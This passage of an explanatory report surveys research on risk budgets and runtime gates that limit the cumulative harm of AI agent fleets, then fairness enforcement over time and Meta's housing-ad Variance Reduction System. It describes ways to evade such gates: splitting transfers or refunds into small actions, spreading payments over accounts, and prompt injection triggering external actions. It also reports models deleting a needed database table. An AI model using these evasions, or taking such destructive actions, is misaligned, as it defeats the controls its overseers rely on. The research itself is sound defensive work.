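Suppose a company lets its AI agents take any action with at most a 1% chance of serious harm. This rule allows actions with a 0.1% chance, but if the agents take 1,000 of them and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk under 1%, the company could allow at most ten of these actions.

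Limiting total risk therefore requires a running total, as limiting spending does. The simplest total is the sum of each action's probability of causing harm. This sum is a safe estimate because the chance of at least one harm can never exceed it, whether or not the risks are independent.

However, the sum can overestimate the total risk. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents in 180 scenarios, allowing up to 4 exchanges with a simulated attacker in one test and up to 10 in another. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every exchange had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to about 76%. The increase may have been smaller because some runs ended early, and because agents probably fail quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

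### The irreversibility budget

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop and ask for permission when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. A group of agents can also share a limit. In one example, eight surveillance drones have 5 units each but only 25 together, so they can't all use their full allowance.

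Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, turn this idea into an accounting system. In their main example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company accepts at most $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. When a supplier's prices jump, each agent has good reason to buy immediately, so they all order at once.

A trusted program that the agents can't alter holds the accounts. There is one for each agent, one for each workflow (a group of agents working on the same process) and one for the whole company. Before an order goes out, the program takes three steps:

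1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, ignoring how the agent describes it. If the type is unclear, it assumes the most expensive one that fits.
2. It sets a price based on the loss that could remain after cancellations, refunds and other recovery.
3. It reserves this amount in all three accounts at once, or refuses the order if any account would go over its limit.

The reservations work like those for token costs, but the amount reserved is an estimate of a possible loss. In the paper's simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less. The program reserves 52% of the value, which covers the loss in 95% of cases. A $20,000 order uses up $10,400 of the budget, so the budget allows 24 such orders. On average, the company loses 25% of their value, or $120,000 in total, which is 48% of the budget.

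### How the fleet overspent

With the simulation's settings, the fifty agents propose about 24 orders in normal conditions and another 125 in a short burst after the price alert. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler applied only individual limits, every order passed, but losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the company's limit.

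Losses reached 9.7 times the $250,000 collective limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. This growth follows from the setup, because losses rose in proportion to the number of agents while the limit stayed fixed. With only ten agents, the individual limits were enough. The experiment confirms that checking each agent separately doesn't ensure that total losses stay within a collective limit, but it can't show how often real companies face such bursts.

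Two other comparisons depend less on the size of the fleet. With an emergency stop that halted all orders once losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if the stop detected them immediately, and at 2.2 times if detection was delayed by the length of the burst. In the other comparison, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual checks let all of it through, but the shared budget let through only $459,000.

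Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for bursts in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, attackers hide instructions in material the agents read. On average, a single hidden instruction led to the same type of external action in 84% of the runs exposed to it. This supports the assumption that agents react similarly to a shared trigger, although it doesn't measure the resulting losses.

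### The actuarial gate

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows a method from insurance. Each type of action has a safe default, which is a less drastic alternative fixed in advance. Instead of deleting a database table, for example, the agent records a proposal to delete it. Instead of paying a large refund, it drafts one for a person to approve. The price of an action is the risk it adds compared with its safe default:

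price = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

Here ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number. The standard choice in Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, is

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γL)),

where a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose deleting a table has a 1% chance of costing $10,000, and the safe default costs nothing. The average loss is $100. If L is in thousands of dollars, the price is about $170 for γ = 0.1 and about $1,800 for γ = 0.5.

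The gate adds a margin for estimation error to get the action's reserve. If the reserve fits into the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default or refers the decision to a person. The gate doesn't return the reserve to the budget, even if the action turns out to be harmless.

The guarantee relies on dividing the tolerated risk among the actions, as with repeated checks of an average. Suppose each action's reserve has only a small probability of failing to cover the loss that action adds, whatever has happened so far. If these probabilities sum to at most α, the total added loss stays within the total reserve throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the failures are related.

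But the condition on each reserve is hard to meet. With 1,000 actions and α = 5%, each reserve may fail in at most one of 20,000 cases. Ordinary conformal calibration needs at least 19,999 comparable past cases to certify this, and few companies have that many for an action such as deleting a table.

### Results in four environments

Chen tested the gate on simulated customer refunds, recorded agent runs for an online shop and an airline, and database maintenance by three AI models. The table shows the budget at which the gate released half of the agents' authority, meaning half of the priced actions, weighted by importance in the first three environments:

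| Environment | Test material | Budget for half of the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated cases | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded runs | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 replayed runs | 6,457 |

The budgets differ by a factor of 22 and are larger when the worst actions are harder to undo. But Chen set the prices, so the differences partly reflect Chen's assumptions about losses.

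On refunds, the gate did better than a simple cap on each action. The cap released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, while the gate with a budget of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. In the database environment, the result depended mainly on whether the budget was large enough to allow a table deletion. At 6,250, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, just above the amount a deletion uses, 53% of runs deleted one, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without the gate.

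In a smaller live test, the three models worked directly on a database. A budget of 500 prevented all losses in 30 runs, but only because every harmful action would have exceeded it. In one of the two tasks, a table looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted it in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. A budget limits how many dangerous actions an agent can take, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that fits within it.

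Chen also tested whether splitting an action reduces the reserve it requires. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons required none, because each was small enough for automatic approval. The improved gate adds up all payments to the same customer over a period and requires a reserve of 1.5 times the part of the total above $50. The first coupon then requires no reserve and the other nine require 75 each, for the same total of 675.

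With a budget of 500, this rule would still let seven coupons through before the money ran out. Chen therefore has the gate price the whole series before paying the first coupon. This works only if the gate can detect the series in time. An agent could also avoid the combined price by spreading payments over several customer accounts, unless the gate can link those accounts.

### Permitted steps, forbidden sequences

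Some combinations of actions are dangerous even if each action alone would be cheap. Reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may sending an email to an outside address. But an agent that reads the database and then sends the email may be leaking data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose to judge each action by the steps before it. They define a policy as a function

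π(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared record),

whose value between 0 and 1 is the probability that the action violates the policy. The shared record contains facts about other agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data.

To prevent leaks, the program that enforces the policies can record the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read so far, such as 4 out of 5. If the agent then proposes an external email, the policy returns 0.8, and the program can block the email or ask a person. If the agent sends the email before reading anything, the policy returns 0. A gate can also enforce a stricter policy that forbids the email, like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

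If several policies apply, the program combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which treats them as independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the program may block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

Kaptein and colleagues also propose a risk budget for a fleet of agents, which limits the expected sum of the tasks' scores. Their formula counts only the score at the last step of each task. If an agent sends a suspicious email and then saves a harmless note, the leak policy returns 0 for the note, and the email doesn't count toward the budget. A working version would have to count each risky step when it happens.

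The paper contains no experiments, but *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a system that checks each step against rules on permissions, data, budgets and approvals. The system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. But the 5.2% of violations it missed can still add up over many runs.

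### Risk has no meter

The main objection to all these budgets is that nobody can directly observe how much risk an action used. A bill shows what a model call cost, but an action that went well may have had a 0.1% or a 1% chance of causing harm. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of action causes harm at most 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 cases with no harm, and the result applies only if future cases resemble those.

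Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of actions with that score are violations, but checking this requires more human-labeled runs than exist yet. The scores in software from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, currently indicate only how serious a concern is.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler respond that prices should be set too high rather than too low, because refused orders are easier to notice than hidden risks. In their simulation, charging half the correct price led to losses above the limit in 32% of runs. Charging four times the correct price kept losses down, but agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. The ledger guarantees only that the sum of the prices stays within the budget, so actual losses can exceed the budget if the prices are wrong.

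Some pricing rules assign a price of zero to small risks. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. A price that covers the loss in 95% of cases is zero, because 99.9% of cases involve no loss. The budget would then allow 1,000 such actions, which it should prevent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their measure has weaknesses and mention expected shortfall as an alternative. This is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here it is $20,000, so a budget of $250,000 would allow only 12 of these actions.

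Some evidence suggests that even rough risk estimates can help. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent run a single risk budget. The system generates several possible outcomes for a proposed step, scores their risk using fixed rules and a language model, and compares the worst scores with the remaining budget. If the step is too risky, the agent has to try another.

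On one benchmark, the average success rate of attacks through the user's request fell from 77% to 45% across four models, and the agents remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. A 45% success rate is still far from a limit on total risk, and the scores don't correspond to a probability or a sum of money.

Pan and colleagues also report that removing the shared budget hurt safety more than removing any other part of the defense. But removing it left no limit, and for one model the attack success rates were exactly the same as with no defense. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether one shared budget works better than a separate limit for each step.

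*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) limits the risk of a whole run instead of setting a limit for each step. It combines the risk scores of all the steps into one score, then uses complete past runs to choose the highest score the system will accept. This method allows the steps within a run to depend on each other in complicated ways. But the score is available only after the run finishes, which is too late to prevent an irreversible step unless the system has delayed that step.

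### Harms with a common cause

Adding up prices works best when losses are independent, because low losses on some actions tend to offset high losses on others. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a shared trigger that also makes recovery harder, cutting the company's average recovery from 75% of an order's value to 25%. Each order in the burst then loses 75% of its value on average, but the program still charges 52%. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the accounts showed no problem.

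Raising prices during the burst solved this only if the program detected the change almost immediately. When it took a tenth of the burst to react, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and when it took a fifth, raising prices made no difference.

Insurers have the same difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price the losses that many customers would suffer at once if an AI provider failed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this risk as low or manageable for now, but predicts that it will grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers.

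Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm. If the risks are independent, one agent causes harm on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is roughly one in ten million. If all the harms come from a single flaw in a shared model, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 agents cause harm at once and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of harms is one in both cases, so a budget based on expected harm can't distinguish them.

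In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that no amount of monitoring can remove this shared risk. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, recommend limiting in advance the dependence on any single model. Their proof assumes that controls during a run can't intercept the irreversible event. A gate that checks actions beforehand can stop those it recognizes as dangerous, so the result applies mainly to harms that the gate misses. The numbers in their models are illustrative, so they don't show how large this remaining risk is.

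### Budgets that run out early

Even when each action's risk is measured correctly, early actions of little value can use up the risk budget before an important one arrives. In the purchasing simulation, routine orders typically used about 85% of the budget. Only 14% of the orders in the burst went through, and later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. The basic rule approves orders in the sequence they arrive, whereas the pacing methods for money compare each purchase's value with its cost.

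Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several remedies. Giving an out-of-control workflow its own smaller budget raised the share of orders that another workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93% of activity after the burst, but allowed up to $75,000 in losses beyond the original budget. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs.

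Renewing the allowed risk frequently keeps agents working, but the risk accumulates over the renewals. If a company allows a 1% risk of serious harm each day and uses it fully, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is about 97%, assuming the days are independent. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the company could allow only about 0.003% a day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest using short periods to contain bursts and longer ones to contain slow campaigns.

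## What does late or tight correction cost, and who bears it?

An enforcer cannot undo an overrun of a risk budget, but it can bring an acceptance rate back to its target through later decisions. The burden of that correction falls on later applicants. How many are affected depends on the length of the record, the tightness of the limit and when the enforcer starts.

### The length of a repair

Suppose a lender has accepted 65% of its first t applicants and has to bring the rate down to 60%. The fastest way is to refuse every new applicant. After k refusals the rate is 0.65t / (t + k), which is at most 0.6 once k reaches t/12.

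| Decisions so far | Refusals in a row |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 834 |

A longer record takes more decisions to correct because each decision can move an average of t decisions by at most 1/t. If the classifier keeps recommending 65% of applicants, about 55 of the 84 people in the second row are denied a loan they would otherwise have received.

A gentler repair takes longer. If the lender still accepts a share r of applicants during the repair, it needs 0.05t / (0.6 − r) more decisions, where t is the number already made. With r = 0.5 and t = 1,000, that is 500 decisions. The gentler repair also reverses more acceptances, about 75 instead of 55, because the classifier keeps recommending too many people during the longer repair.

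A gap between two groups can take much longer to repair if one group is small. In the Bank Marketing dataset, the protected group is 2.6% of the people, so a repair that needs nine decisions about that group takes about 350 applicants. The enforcer could adjust the majority's rate instead, but that takes many more interventions because the majority's record is longer.

### Waiting for a deadline

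Starting late can concentrate interventions on the last applicants without increasing the total number. Suppose the lender may accept at most 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the classifier recommends 65% of them, or about 650. The enforcer has to reverse about 50 acceptances no matter when it starts. If it waits until the lender has accepted 600 people, which happens after about 923 decisions, it has to refuse all of the remaining 77 or so, and the reversals fall on that group.

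Waiting to correct avoids more reversals when the classifier may meet the limit on its own. If its true acceptance rate is 60%, about half of all runs end within the limit of 600 acceptances, and an enforcer that waits reverses only about 6 acceptances on average. An enforcer that keeps the rate at or below 60% after every decision reverses 12 or 13, because it also corrects excesses that later refusals would have offset. If the true rate is 65%, waiting avoids only two or three reversals out of more than 50.

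In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues propose a rule that intervenes only when the chance of meeting the target unaided falls below a chosen level, such as 95%. With a classifier that accepts 55% of applicants, this chance starts above 99.9%, so the enforcer does nothing at first. With a rate of 65%, it starts at about 1 in 2,000, so the enforcer refuses about the first 113 applicants to bring the chance up to 95%. (This assumes that it reverses only acceptances. As printed, the rule would also turn refusals into acceptances during this time.)

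An enforcer that waits also loses the choice of whom to refuse. Suppose the cost of reversing an acceptance is spread evenly from 0 for the most borderline applicants to 1 for the strongest. An enforcer that refuses everyone at the end incurs an average cost of 0.5 per reversal, or 25 for 50 reversals. One that starts with the first applicant can limit its 50 reversals to the weakest thirteenth of the acceptances, for a total cost of about 2. A shield that calculates a table of expected costs would therefore start early if it were given these costs.

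An enforcer can also start too late to succeed. After 950 decisions, the classifier would typically have accepted about 617 people, and refusing everyone after that could not bring the count back to 600. A program can avoid this by counting acceptances, but a manager who reviews the figures once a month might not notice in time. If the requirement limits a gap between groups, the latest point at which enforcement can still succeed also depends on who applies next, so it is harder to recognize.

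### The price of a tight limit

An operator could avoid long corrections by always keeping the average close to its target. In November 2026, Gui and colleagues proved how much the operator gives up by doing this when the average is the error rate of a conformal prediction method, which outputs sets of possible answers.

Let E be the number of errors in the first T predictions minus the number that the target allows. With a target of 10%, for example, 112 errors in 1,000 predictions give E = 12. The constraint is that, for every T and whatever the data,

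|E| ≤ κ × T^(1 − β),

where κ is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. A larger β means a tighter limit. Dividing by T shows that the error rate has to stay within κ/T^β of the target.

To measure the cost, Gui and colleagues compare the program with an ideal one that knows how the data arise and has exactly the target chance of error on every prediction. The cost is the number of predictions on which one of the two errs and the other doesn't. They assume that the data are in fact well behaved, meaning independent and from an unchanging source, although the program can't rely on this. The lowest cost that any program can guarantee then grows like

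T^max(1/2, β).

For 10,000 predictions and κ = 1, ignoring constants in the cost, this gives:

| β | Largest allowed excess or shortfall of errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The phase transition is at β = 1/2. Below it, a tighter limit doesn't make the cost grow any faster, because the cost of learning from the data is already about √T. Above it, the limit determines the cost.

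The threshold comes from the natural fluctuation of errors. By chance, even the ideal program makes too many errors in some runs and too few in others. With a 10% target, the standard deviation of E is 0.3√T, or 30 after 10,000 predictions. A limit of 631 hardly ever affects such a program, but a limit of 16 affects it repeatedly.

The proof divides the run into blocks just long enough for the ideal program's E to move further than the limit allows. For β = 0.7 and 10,000 predictions, again ignoring constants, a block has about 250 predictions, and E typically moves by about 16 within it. A program that obeys the limit must therefore depart from the ideal one about 16 times per block, or about 630 times over the 40 blocks.

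This part of the proof uses only the sequence of errors and correct answers, so it applies equally to acceptances and refusals. An enforcer with a tight limit has to overturn many decisions even if the classifier's rate is exactly on target. The simple rule, which is a case of β = 1, overturned about 45% of the decisions of a classifier already at its 65% target.

### Truncation

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the lowest possible growth in cost. It runs ordinary conformal prediction and checks the limit before each prediction:

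- If another error would take E above the limit, it outputs the set of all possible answers, which can't miss.
- If another correct answer would take E below the limit on the other side, it outputs an empty set, which always misses.
- Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged.

For example, let κ and β both be 0.5. After 1,000 predictions the limit on E is 15.8, so a 10% target allows at most 115 errors. If the first 999 predictions already contain 115 errors, the program outputs every possible answer for the next one.

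Gui and colleagues simulated 500 runs of 250,000 predictions each, with a 10% target. Every run stayed within its limit. With β = 0.3, truncation changed almost no predictions. With β = 0.5 and β = 0.7, the number of changed predictions grew roughly as √T and T^0.7, respectively, which matches the theory.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its threshold after every outcome. In the tests, it used shrinking steps chosen to give the same guarantee, and its cost grew faster than truncation's at all three values of β, even though it started from the ideal threshold. Truncation does better because it leaves the predictions unchanged until the limit is close.

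Truncation gives useless answers to people whose cases arrive when the limit is close. A patient gets a set of every possible diagnosis if the scan comes after too many errors, and an empty set if it comes after too few. The measure of cost counts only disagreements about errors, so it ignores how large or informative the sets are. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the data drift.

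### Noisy measurements

Truncation relies on an exact count of past errors, but the use of a resource such as energy is often known only from noisy meter readings or sampled estimates. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, studies how well a program can keep to a limit when its information is this imprecise.

The paper measures budget violation, which is the largest net overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds. This equals the size of the battery needed to cover the overspending, if underspending recharges it. For example, if a program alternates between 1 unit under its allowance and 1 unit over, its budget violation is 1, even though it overspends in half the rounds.

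Aggarwal proves that if a program keeps budget violation to the order of √T, its worst-case regret against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to T. The proof uses two situations that look almost the same. In each round of both, the program chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. Every choice is within the limit in situation A, but any choice above 0 overspends by ρx in situation B.

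The average meter readings in the two situations differ only by ρ. If ρ is about 1/√T, noise can hide this difference for the whole run. A program that is cautious enough for B therefore gives up income in A. If V is the guaranteed limit on the expected budget violation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

worst-case regret ≥ (T/4) × e^(−4V²/(σ²T)).

With σ = 2 and V = √T, the regret is at least 9% of T, or about 920 after 10,000 rounds and 92,000 after a million. With σ = 1, it is at least 0.5% of T, so better measurements lower this minimum substantially.

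Loosening the budget limit slightly avoids the problem. Over T rounds, Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps regret to the order of √T if budget violation may grow like √(T log T). The extra factor, √(log T), grows by only 22% between 10,000 and a million rounds. A looser limit doesn't work when every overspend counts separately, as with a power line that could overheat. In that case, if the distribution of the noise isn't known, either the regret or the total overspend must grow in proportion to T.

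### Equal applicants at different times

In the example with 1,000 applicants, an enforcer that waits lets the lender accept the 900th applicant and refuse an identical 950th, though neither caused the excess.

This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) states it as

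|xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ K × d(i, j),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the decisions about two people, d(i, j) measures how much the people differ in relevant ways, and K is a constant. For identical applicants, d is 0, so the decisions have to be the same. Someone still has to choose which differences are relevant.

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, extend this principle to people who arrive at different times. They distinguish two versions:

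- Fairness-across-time requires similar treatment whenever people arrive.
- Fairness-in-hindsight compares each person only with those who came before. Decisions may become more favorable over time, but not less.

They compare the second version to legal precedent and to customers judging a price by past prices. Late correction violates both versions, because the 950th applicant can compare their treatment with the 900th applicant's.

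Fairness-across-time makes an institution that is still learning repeat its early mistakes. Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank in a new market that doesn't know whether young borrowers are more likely to default. The bank must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount as the first, even after it discovers that the amount was a mistake, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Under fairness-in-hindsight, the bank can start with small loans for everyone and offer larger ones once it knows more, and its average regret shrinks to zero in a wide range of settings. However, the bank may learn slowly because small loans rarely default.

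For an enforcer, fairness-in-hindsight means being strict at first and more lenient later. The rule that refuses about the first 113 applicants and then mostly stops intervening comes close to this, but it shifts the burden from late applicants to early ones, who would be unlikely to consider it fair. Gupta and Kamble accept this consequence because they count a decision as fair if it was fair relative to the record at the time. They also describe a compromise by Heidari and Krause, which requires similar treatment only for people who arrive within a certain time of each other. An enforcer could meet this requirement by changing its standards slowly.

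### The case for totals

The opposing view is that an institution should answer for its results as a whole. Cano and colleagues note that regulators usually assess fairness after a fixed time or at regular intervals, such as every quarter or year. Supporters can also point out that leaving a biased system uncorrected harms members of the group it keeps refusing.

Limited capacity creates a similar conflict even when group fairness isn't at issue. A university course with 100 places turns away the 101st qualified applicant, and few people would say this wrongs the applicant. *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems* (Lechowicz, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem for resources such as cloud computing. A provider can charge a fixed price, which treats customers alike over time, or vary the price to get more value from its capacity. The paper presents an algorithm with a setting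 for choosing between the two, and proves that its trade-off is the best possible for algorithms that don't use predictions. *Fairer LP-based Online Allocation via Analytic Center* (2021) also requires allocation decisions to be individually fair and consistent over time.

Whether late reversals are justified depends mainly on the purpose of the total. If the total is the goal itself, as with the bilingual team, late reversals achieve it, although the whole burden falls on a few people. The case for them is much weaker if the total only serves as evidence of how a lender treats individuals. Accepting one member of a group in December doesn't compensate another whom the lender wrongly refused in January. If the gap arose by chance, there was no mistreatment to correct. In both cases, late reversals improve the statistics without making the lender's treatment of people fairer, and the lender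 would do better to examine its classifier.

### Spreading the burden

An enforcer that knows the classifier's 65% rate can spread the 50 reversals over the whole run. It can do this by lot or by setting a higher bar from the start. With the costs assumed earlier, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Who loses a recommended loan | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone at the end | About 50 of the last 77 applicants | 25 |
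| Reverse acceptances by lot | Each recommended applicant with a 7.7% chance | 25 |
| Set a higher bar from the start | The weakest 50 or so recommended applicants | 2 |

The higher bar best answers the objection from individual fairness, because identical applicants get the same result whenever they apply. Under the lottery, they have equal chances but can get different results, and a very strong applicant can be denied a loan.

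The energy shields of Cano and colleagues also reverse decisions at random, but with a probability that depends on the record. In the earlier example with a target of 50%, the energy shield reverses 23% of acceptances when the average is exactly on target. One more acceptance raises this to 43% after ten decisions, but only from 23.0% to 23.2% after 1,000. Neighboring applicants can therefore face quite different risks of reversal early on, but almost the same risk once the record is long.

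Neither the lottery nor the higher bar guarantees the limit by itself. Both bring the expected number of acceptances down to 600, so about half of all runs would still exceed the limit. Aiming for 575 would reduce this to about 5% of runs, but would require about 75 reversals instead of 50. If the lender instead aims for 600 and refuses everyone once it has accepted that many, it stays within the limit with about 56 reversals on average. Only about 6 of these fall on people who apply after the limit is reached.

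Early correction needs a good estimate of the classifier's acceptance rate. If the true rate were 60% instead of 65%, reversing one acceptance in 13 from the start would make about 46 people lose their loans, compared with only about 6 if the lender had waited. Even an estimate from 1,000 decisions can be off by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5-point excess. A lender with several thousand past decisions from the same classifier can justify starting early, while one with a new classifier has more reason to wait.

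## What happens when deployed services enforce such requirements?

Most of the enforcers above have run only in simulations or on recorded data. The best-documented deployment is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which began adjusting who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram in the United States in January 2023.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its software for choosing who sees an ad discriminated by race, sex and other traits when it delivered housing ads. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Meta built a system to do this. It also paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

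### The gap between eligible and actual audiences

The eligible audience of an ad consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw, so someone who saw 600 counts twice as much as someone who saw 300. Meta compares each group's share of this audience with its share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person:

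gap = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Meta calls this quantity "variance," although it differs from statistical variance. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of the impressions go to men, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from men to women would close it.

The settlement uses limits of 10% and 5%. A 10% gap can put a group at a large disadvantage. In this example, women get only two-thirds as many impressions as men. A group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience could get no impressions, and the gap would still be only 10%, so the ad would meet the looser limit.

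### Targets and results

In each four-month period, Meta has to keep a minimum share of its ads within these limits, not every ad. The requirement is therefore a rate across ads, and each ad is itself judged by a rate. These are the targets and results for ads with at least 300 impressions. They come from two reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

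| Ads that must be within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan.–April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap of at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender gap of at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race gap of at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race gap of at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

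Meta met every target in both periods, but in mid-2024 about one ad in six still had a race gap above 10%. Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

One reason for exempting the smallest ads and setting looser requirements for other small ads is that gender gaps can arise by chance when an ad has few impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and each impression is equally likely to go to either, about 7% of ads with 300 impressions will have a gender gap above 5%, compared with about 0.1% of ads with 1,000 impressions.

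If Meta misses a target, it has to explain why and describe how it will meet the target in the next period. There is no automatic penalty, but after two misses in a row, either side can start a dispute process, which can end in court.

The agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the last part of the term or has kept the system running since.

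### Estimated race and added noise

Meta asks users for their gender but not their race. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using US census statistics, and counts a person as a member of a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to each group's total to protect privacy.

Both steps affect whether an ad appears to meet the limits. Guidehouse tested this on made-up users and ads:

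| Method | Average race gap | Ads within 10% | Ads within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, no noise | 5.0% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| 50% threshold, with noise | 6.7% | 85.3% | 32.9% |
| 60% threshold, no noise | 9.3% | 59.5% | 12.9% |

Noise usually makes compliance harder, because it makes two nearly matching distributions differ more. It can also make a single ad's result almost meaningless. Over 30 repetitions with identical impressions, one ad's measured gap ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

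The choice of threshold matters even more in this test. Guidehouse accepted 50% because it is common practice, but the research it cites supports anything from 50% to 60%. The figures show that a company can pass or fail the same target depending on this seemingly minor technical choice. They come from artificial data, so they can't be used to estimate how much a 60% threshold would change Meta's real results.

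### Adjusting the bids

Ads on Meta's platforms compete in an auction each time a user reaches a slot for an ad. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the system intervenes. It multiplies the advertiser's bid by an adjustable factor:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

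A controller chooses whether to raise the bid, and in one version it can also lower it. Engineers at Meta set the increase so that it would bring a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the decrease so that it would send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the ad's current gap for each group, but not the user's race or gender. It therefore has to learn which kinds of users tend to belong to the group that has seen the ad too rarely. In training, it gets one score for a whole batch of impressions. Suppose women have seen too few impressions of an ad, and the next batch of 15 goes to nine women and six men. The score is 9 − 6 = 3. Over many batches, the controller learns how much showing the ad to each kind of user contributes to the score.

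Separate controllers for gender and race vote on each adjustment, and a tie means no change. They react only to the direction of a gap, so a 1% gap triggers the same increase as a 20% gap. But the feedback controllers for rankings and running averages correct more strongly as the error grows.

The system also reacts late because it measures the gap only after each batch and makes no adjustments during the first one, according to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023). With batches of 15, an ad with 15,000 impressions has 1,000 batches, while an ad with 150 has ten. Smaller batches would allow more corrections but weaken privacy.

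Noise adds to the difficulty for small ads, because each batch gets its own noise. Suppose the noise in a group's count has a standard deviation of 3 impressions per batch. Over ten batches, the standard deviation grows to 3 × √10, or about 9.5, which is 6% of 150 impressions. Over 1,000 batches, it grows to about 95, which is 0.6% of 15,000 impressions.

In a two-week live test, the version that could only raise bids cut the number of ads with a gender gap above 10% by 54%, and the number with a race gap above 10% by 30%. The version that could also lower bids cut these numbers by 76% and 54%. Timmaraju and colleagues don't report how many ads exceeded the limit beforehand. Both versions did better in simulation, where the reductions for race were 14 to 20 percentage points larger.

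### Fewer people reached

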